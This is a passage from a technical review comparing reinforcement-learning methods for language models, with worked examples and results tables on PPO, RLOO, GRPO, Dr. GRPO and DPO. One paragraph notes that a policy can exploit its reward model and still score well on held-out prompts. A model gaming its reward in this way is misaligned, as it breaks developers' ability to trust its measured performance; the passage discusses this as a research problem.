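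*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends giving every algorithm a comparable chance to perform well, which does not mean giving them all the same settings. *Ultra-DPO* shows how hard this is to arrange. It repaired its PPO baseline in several ways, including training the critic for 50 steps before the policy's first update and penalizing missing end tokens. But although PPO has more settings than DPO or SimPO, another method that trains on preference pairs, it then got the smallest search. The search covered 15 combinations for PPO (five KL coefficients and three learning rates), 24 for DPO and 120 for SimPO.

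A comparison of PPO and DPO can give both methods the same number of trials or the same computing time. A PPO run takes more computing time than a DPO run, so equal computing time gives DPO more trials. Equal trials are more useful for finding out how good each method can get, while equal computing time is more useful for deciding which to use on a fixed budget. A paper should state which of the two it held equal.

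Tuning can also favour PPO. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes an extensive search for PPO's best settings on mathematics and medical questions. The team then used those settings as the starting point for GRPO and its own method, TEMPO. This makes the PPO baseline strong, but settings chosen for a method with a critic may not suit GRPO.

A setting can score best because of a lucky random seed. If luck caused the entire three-point spread in the example, the winning setting would fall back to about 50 when run again. To correct for this, researchers can choose settings first and then repeat the chosen ones with new seeds. Even four seeds are too few to estimate well how often a method fails. Two failures in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

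How the team picks the winning run also matters. *Probing Preference Representations* tried to avoid over-optimisation by keeping the checkpoint with the best reward score on held-out prompts. This helps if the reward falls later in training, but it can't detect a policy that exploits the reward model, because such a policy also scores well on new prompts. The two broken 1-billion-parameter runs in the replication would have done well under this rule.

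Finally, the baseline should use the best recipe known for the task. For long reasoning in 2026, this means pretraining the critic and using final rewards as its targets, as in VC-PPO. Beating a PPO baseline that lacks these changes mostly reproduces a known failure of PPO.

### Whether the need for tuning counts against PPO

One could argue that PPO is a worse method because it needs so much tuning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists seven PPO settings that affect one another, including the KL coefficient, the clip range and the sampling temperature. Testing every combination of three values for each would take 2,187 runs.

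This objection is fair for anyone who can do only a few training runs. Suppose one PPO setting in ten scores 60 and the rest score 40, while a simpler method scores 55 with any setting. Someone who tries PPO settings at random needs fourteen runs before the expected best score exceeds 55. A user limited to three runs should therefore pick the simpler method, even though PPO can reach a higher score.

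The objection is weaker when someone else has already searched for good settings. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for three model sizes and published the rest of their settings, so others working on the same task can start from those. It is uncertain how far this reduces the need for tuning, because two of their own small runs failed, and VAPO's recipe did poorly when the *EasyPPO* team applied it to other tasks.

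A paper can measure how much tuning each method needs by plotting the method's best score against the number of trials. Without such a plot, a win over PPO at default settings suggests that the new method is easier to use, but doesn't show which method is better after tuning. Simpler methods also have settings to tune. GRPO removes the critic's settings, but its users have to choose how many responses to compare for each prompt.

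## Replacing the value model with group averages: RLOO and GRPO

A simple way to predict the reward for a prompt is to sample several responses and average their rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) both do this, so neither needs a critic.

### Both estimators on one prompt

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others. For $k$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the advantage of response $i$ is

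$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar{r}$, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under RLOO, the other three rewards average 0 for the correct answer, so its advantage is +1. For each wrong answer, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its advantage is −0.33. Under GRPO, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

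RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of the baseline because a baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated. GRPO breaks this rule by including that reward in the group mean, but the effect is small. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages in the example are 0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying them by 4/3 gives RLOO's. Common optimisers largely cancel this constant factor.

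The methods also usually differ in how they update the policy. RLOO treats the whole response as one action, while GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clip for each token. Either advantage estimate would work with either update.

### What a group average saves and loses

Removing the critic saves its memory, its training and its settings, but group averages have costs of their own.

One cost is variety. A batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts with a critic, but only 32 with groups of 16.

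Another drawback is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. If an answer starts with the right method and then makes an arithmetic slip, GRPO lowers the probability of the method as much as that of the slip. This evens out over many samples because the right method also appears in correct answers, but training needs more samples to identify which tokens mattered.

When all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers in a group are wrong 85% of the time. A critic used only as a baseline would add little here, because even if it correctly predicted 0.01, each wrong answer would get an advantage of only −0.01. A critic helps more when lambda is below 1, because it can then give a positive advantage to a promising step in a failed answer.

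### The objection to dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, gives prompts unequal weight. If the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails a problem, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger.

For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of $p$. With it, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out, the update follows

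$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

One extra percentage point of success therefore counts five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%.

The effect of this is limited because a success rate near 0 or 1 is also harder to change. If a single log-odds parameter controls the success rate $p$, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that parameter is $p(1-p)$. A problem with a 50% success rate then produces a gradient 25 times as large as one with a 1% success rate without division by the standard deviation, and five times as large with it. GRPO still learns most from problems of medium difficulty, but less exclusively than it would without the division.

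Small groups limit the distortion further. Wei and colleagues point out that a group of 16 with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it can weight one such group at most about twice as heavily as another.

Continuous rewards have no such floor. Rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, even if the difference is only noise in the reward model. In one of Wei and colleagues' simulated control tasks, some groups had standard deviations hundreds of times larger than others, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it. In their other control settings, the division made almost no difference. The objection is therefore more serious for reward models and rubric scores than for right-or-wrong answers.

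Liu and colleagues also object to the way GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in long wrong answers, so wrong answers tend to get longer.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it kept reasoning performance at about the same level and made wrong answers much shorter. The experiment removed both divisions together, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source PPO implementations, including TRL's and verl's, so the length problem isn't specific to GRPO.

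### The 2024 case against PPO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) made the first strong case against PPO in preference training. It argued that fine-tuning a pretrained model is much easier than the problems PPO was built for, so most of PPO's components are unnecessary.

The team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogues. On each task, all the methods below used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses with the original ones in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent:

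| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, 2 responses per prompt | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
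| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. It also beat RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on the best response in each group and throws the rest away.

The rows in between help to explain the gap. Setting PPO's lambda to 1 and removing the clip and the probability ratio gives the plain policy gradient, which gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points over PPO. REINFORCE treats the response as a single action and replaces the critic with a running average of past rewards, which added at most 3 more points. Moving from REINFORCE to RLOO with two responses per prompt added 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points, though sampling also takes longer with RLOO.

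In separate tests, the team trained PPO with a lambda of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. Removing the clip did no harm, even when the team also removed the probability ratio. The clip had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, which is not surprising, since the team took only two update steps per batch and every ratio is 1 at the first step.

These results are good evidence that preference training can work without a critic, but weaker evidence that RLOO beats a well-tuned PPO. About 20 of the 32 points on Llama came from changes that keep the critic. PPO's Llama responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. This looks like the drift towards short responses that Yuan and colleagues later traced to a badly trained critic. A judge looking for helpful answers is unlikely to prefer such short ones.

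The replication by Huang and colleagues also suggests that PPO's 67.6% win rate was well below what it can reach. Their tuned PPO won nearly 80% of the time with the same size of Pythia model and the same kind of Reddit summaries, although the judges differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Why a good starting model makes PPO's machinery less necessary

PPO's clip helps prevent destructive updates, and bootstrapping from the critic reduces noise in the advantage estimates. Both matter a lot for a robot controller that starts from random weights. A language model starts from pretraining and SFT, so it already writes sensible answers. Its rewards are therefore informative from the first batch, and a small learning rate is enough to improve it.

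Probability is also concentrated on a few tokens at each step. In the Llama SFT model, Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token, the most likely next token had a probability of about 60% on average. The 16 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, together had more than 90% of the probability.

To see why this reduces noise, take the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. Its average squared size is

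$$1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$$

This is almost 1 if the policy spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, and about 0.02 if one token has a probability of 0.99. An average top probability of 60% guarantees only that the figure is below 0.64, a reduction of at least about a third. The concentration may therefore reduce the noise less than the small number of plausible tokens suggests.

The noise also adds up over the length of the response. Ahmadian and colleagues studied short summaries and dialogues, and their conclusions don't fully apply to long reasoning. VC-PPO did better there with a lambda of 0.95 or 0.99 than with 1, and Qi and colleagues saw training collapse without any limit on updates.

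### How batch size changes the result

Wei and colleagues argue that the choice between PPO and GRPO depends on the number of responses per update. They used the same IcePop-style mask for both methods, so their study compares how the methods estimate advantages and doesn't test PPO's clip.

Their explanation concerns the direction of the gradient. Common optimisers largely ignore the gradient's size, so what matters is how closely a batch's gradient points along the true one. The paper approximates the expected cosine of the angle between them as

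$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The alignment $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, and bias in direction lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much individual samples vary.

A critic can reduce the noise, but bootstrapping from its imperfect predictions adds bias. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 400$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. With 100 responses per batch, the cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. The two cosines are equal at about 2,400 responses. GRPO gains more from a larger batch because averaging over more responses reduces noise but doesn't remove bias.

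The theory also suggests that long tasks need larger batches. With a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the upper bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions.

The team checked this account on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million runs. The formula predicted the measured cosines well, with a median error of 0.015 on Pendulum and 0.003 on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and it had lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 to 200 actions. The team did not test it this way on language models.

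For language models, the evidence is the final scores. On mathematics, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three seeds per setting and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to solve tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent lambda, in which a smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks, in per cent:

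| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
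| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller sizes. At the largest sizes, GRPO tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO and beat the heavily bootstrapped version. This fits the theory, since a large batch removes the noise that bootstrapping was meant to reduce but not the bias that bootstrapping adds.

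Batch size mattered more than the choice of method. In mathematics, GRPO gained 8 points when the batch size rose from 4 to 1,024, about three times PPO's largest lead at any batch size. Every mathematics run had the same number of updates, so the runs with larger batches also used far more responses.

The terminal results come from a single training seed, so their error bars cover only repeated evaluations of the same model. Both PPO settings beat GRPO at both smaller batch sizes, which makes pure luck less likely, but the size of the lead is uncertain. All the runs used the same policy learning rate, and tuning it for each batch size might change where GRPO catches up.

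PPO's critics also received extra information: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. Hiding this information from the critic in mathematics changed the benchmark average by at most 0.3 points. The terminal tasks had no such check, and the grading tests might have helped more there.

Wei and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who used batches of 512 and 2,048 short responses, conditions in which a group method should do well. But in mathematics, the most heavily bootstrapped PPO lost to GRPO by only 2 points at a batch size of 1,024. Although accuracy and win rate are different measures, the contrast is another sign that a poor PPO run partly caused the 32-point gap on Llama.

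### Agents that act over many turns

Agent tasks should favour a critic, since one reward at the end has to cover many separate decisions. Liang and colleagues compared methods on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each method ran the same number of environments in parallel, with three seeds. Their PPO baseline treated each turn, meaning one full reply from the agent, as a single step when computing advantages. The table gives success rates in per cent:

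| Task | Model size | RLOO | GRPO | GraphGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 69.7 | 72.8 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 75.5 | 77.6 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| ALFWorld | 14 billion | – | 83.8 | – | 97.9 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 52.1 | 56.8 | 78.7 | 65.6 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 65.7 | 66.1 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| WebShop | 14 billion | – | 77.2 | – | 84.8 |

PPO beat GRPO by 8 to 20 points. However, GraphGPO, which has no critic but gives different steps different credit, came close to PPO in three of four comparisons and beat it by 13 points in the fourth. Much of PPO's lead over GRPO therefore probably comes from assigning credit more finely, which can also be done without a critic. A related method, GiGPO, compares actions that different runs took from identical states, such as the same web page. This suits simulated environments but not free text, where two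 partial responses are almost never identical.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, also compared PPO with GRPO on WebShop, and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They tested PPO with each token as an action and with each turn as an action:

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3, 1.7 billion, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
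| WebShop | Qwen3, 1.7 billion, with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO did not crash, token-level PPO scored about the same, so PPO's advantage in this study was mainly stability. Neither removing the KL penalty nor removing the division by the standard deviation stopped GRPO's crashes. Using more tasks with fewer runs each only delayed them. Li and colleagues attribute the crashes to the noisy group estimates and to giving every turn equal credit.

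Other evidence suggests that using group averages need not make training collapse. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* introduces SAO, a method with a critic and one run per prompt, which its developers also used in training the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In their tests, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but VAPO, which has a critic, also collapsed, after about 90. GRPO remained stable when they added a mask that drops tokens whose probability has moved too far.

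SAO still beat GRPO when both used the mask and batches of 128 runs. It scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO, and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 27.0%. On the mathematics benchmarks, the gap appeared only after about 400 steps. Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that a critic would work better at this batch size.

SAO's lead over GRPO depended on how the team trained the critic. SAO updates the critic twice for each policy update and freezes its attention layers. When the team trained all of the critic's layers, SAO's AIME score fell to 90.6%, below GRPO's, although SAO stayed ahead on the BeyondAIME benchmark. *Li²SAO* (2026) adds that SAO relies on extensive pretraining of the critic, without which the early advantage estimates are unreliable.

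Replacing the critic with a baseline that takes little compute, the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, worked badly. The model scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly below the 80.4% it had scored before reinforcement learning. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that a running average worked as well as a critic, but on much shorter and easier tasks.

The two papers disagree about whether a critic should estimate value per token or per turn. Li and colleagues got better results with turns, while SAO's developers scored 89.8% on AIME with tokens and at most 87.3% with turns after 400 steps. One possible reason is that SAO skips the environment's text when it computes token advantages, which avoids the abrupt jumps between replies that Li and colleagues blame for inaccurate token-level critics. SAO's turns also contain long mathematical reasoning, where credit within a turn may matter more than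 in a shopping task. Neither paper tested these explanations.

### When the critic is worth its cost

A critic increases the GPU time needed to learn from each response, so it saves time overall only if it reduces the number of responses enough to make up for the increase. At the largest batch in the terminal tasks, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less GPU time. If GPU time is proportional to the number of responses, PPO would have to reach GRPO's score with 18 to 29% fewer responses to use the same GPU time.

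PPO did much better at small batches. With 128 responses per update, it matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Training only one model would therefore take about 141 hours in total, still less than half of GRPO's 342. At the largest batch, PPO saved no responses, so its critic only added compute.

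These estimates also leave out the processors that ran the terminal environments. Their cost grows with the number of runs, so including it would make the comparison more favorable to PPO at small batches. The same applies to any task where a run needs paid software, slow experiments or a language model as judge.

Some settings don't allow for a group of responses, because a real user usually reacts to only one. The SAO paper simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. The policy trained with a critic adapted faster than one that used the average of the last 128 rewards, because the average still reflected the old preference.

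RLOO or Dr. GRPO is the better default for short responses that take little compute to sample in large batches. A critic is most likely to be worth training when runs are long and compute-intensive and each update can use only a few hundred of them. Even then, the saving depends on the critic training properly, and someone starting without a proven recipe could easily lose it to tuning.

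## Training on preference pairs without sampling: DPO compared with PPO

RLOO and GRPO remove the critic but still sample and score new responses throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also removes the sampling and the reward model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises.

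### From the reward to the loss

The derivation starts from the closed-form optimum of that objective, $\pi^*$, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, their probabilities changed from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32 under the optimal policy. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −0.84, 0.16 and 1.16, and $\log Z$ is 1.84. Adding 1.84 to each logarithm gives the original rewards.

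$Z$ is impossible to compute for a real language model, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy being trained in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the same loss that one would use to fit a reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\right), \qquad u(y) = \beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

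Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity $u(y)$ acts as an implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrong the implicit rewards are. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 when it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

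Although the DPO loss has no separate KL term, $\beta$ still controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model. For the policy to predict a 73% preference for one response over another, their implicit rewards must differ by 1. This means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference model, which is 2.7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. If each response has 100 tokens, even the larger factor requires changing each token's probability by only about 5%.

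### When DPO and PPO reach the same policy

DPO and PPO have the same optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model gives every response some probability, and the pairs cover enough responses to determine all the reward differences. To produce the same policy, both training runs also have to reach that optimum. Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. This shows that a suitable policy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that DPO will find it from limited data.

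Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible responses. If the pairs in the example compare only A and B, the DPO loss depends only on their relative odds. A policy with probabilities of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32 for A, B and C then has almost the same loss as one with 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90, although the second policy nearly always writes C, which nobody has judged. PPO has a single optimum here because the reward model scores C and the KL penalty discourages drift towards it. That optimum can still be bad if the reward model overrates C.

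In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that any policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. Their counterexample has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one preference pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO can give the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. PPO cannot, because the KL penalty for the third response would be infinite. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but the example with A, B and C shows that the problem can occur without one.

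They also tested both methods on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such responses too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

DPO can also lower its loss while making the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with IPO, a close relative of DPO. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell during training, most of all when the policy trained only on fixed pairs. When both responses in a pair become less likely, the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pairs.

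DPO fails in a different way when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, and training moves these to 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, yet the policy still writes the rejected response four times as often. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy makes the responses people preferred more likely than the ones they rejected, and argue that this condition often fails in practice. The KL penalty is partly the cause. If the reward gap in this example is 1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is still 3.3 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one.

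### DPO's early lead and a better-tuned PPO

In the original experiments, DPO beat PPO. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

The PPO baseline was probably weak. In a test on film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No policy can earn more reward than the optimal policy at the same divergence, so PPO must have fallen well short of the optimum. PPO's 57% also looks low next to the result Huang and colleagues got with a tuned PPO, although their model and judge were different.

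Xu and colleagues then looked for settings that would make PPO stronger. They started with batches of 64 and added three changes in turn. The last one lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of its parameters. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model that training did not use. The others give the percentage of programming problems solved within 5 attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContests):

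| Method | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO with small batches | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

In dialogue, the plain version achieved 94% of the total gain over SFT, but on these programming measures it did worse than no reinforcement learning. A PPO baseline that performs well on chat data can therefore fail badly on a harder task.

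With all three settings, PPO beat DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. The gap shrank to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO when DPO ran in rounds, generating new responses before each round and labelling them with a reward model.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time after PPO and 55.4% after DPO. Much of this gap came from a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO raised the DPO rate to 71.8%. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

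The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in code. On CodeContests, with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. But PPO's gains depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after PPO, slightly below its SFT score of 30.0%.

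DPO scored zero because its run collapsed and produced meaningless code, so the score is little help in estimating how far apart two working methods would be. The training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts. Iterative DPO on APPS did use the model's attempts, but when all of them failed, the team used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. This may have taught the policy to tell the two sources apart by style instead of correctness.

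### Results by category

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points:

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
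|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| All five | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

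PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, but coding was the only category in which it won on every one. Its lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind in safety on average. DPO was more truthful on four of the five. On Nectar, PPO led by 0.3 points on average, but it was 6.6 points ahead in coding and 8.0 behind in truthfulness.

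The overall lead of 0.7 points is also not much larger than the variation between runs. PPO on UltraFeedback averaged 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in another experiment with the same set-up.

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while high-quality preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, concludes from these figures that the field may be working on the wrong variable. The 8% and 2.5% figures are for different abilities, so they are not directly comparable, but the average scores also support this conclusion. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets, a far wider spread than the gap between the two methods.

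A larger reward model helped mainly in mathematics. Increasing its size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8. When the team also took PPO's prompts from GSM8K's training set, GSM8K accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. PPO can use such prompts without preference labels, which offline DPO cannot do.

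### Fresh samples, the reward model or the update rule

PPO trains on new samples, scores them with a separate reward model and has its own update rule. Any of these could explain a lead over DPO. Online DPO helps to separate them. It samples two or more responses from the current policy, and a judge picks a preferred and a rejected one. The policy then takes a DPO step on that pair, without PPO's critic or clipping, and the cycle repeats. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They report that their method beat both offline training and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback in human evaluations on several tasks.

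Tang and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether fresh samples help. They trained 770-million-parameter models on four preference datasets, with an 11-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement. The online and offline versions used the same loss and differed only in whether the pairs were sampled during training or taken from a fixed dataset. Online training reached higher win rates and generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though the team tuned the settings only for the offline version.

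They then saved every pair from the online run and trained an offline policy on them in shuffled order. This policy got the same responses and labels as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. So wider coverage and a reward model's labels don't fully explain the gap. It also matters that the policy trains on responses while it is likely to write them. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be perfectly fresh. On Chatbot Arena, however, even fully shuffled data came close to the online result.

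High-quality responses did not solve the problem either. Pairs generated by the final online policy gave poor results. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, probably because that model's responses are close to what the policy writes at the start of training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also argues theoretically that training on a fixed dataset never corrects bad responses missing from it.

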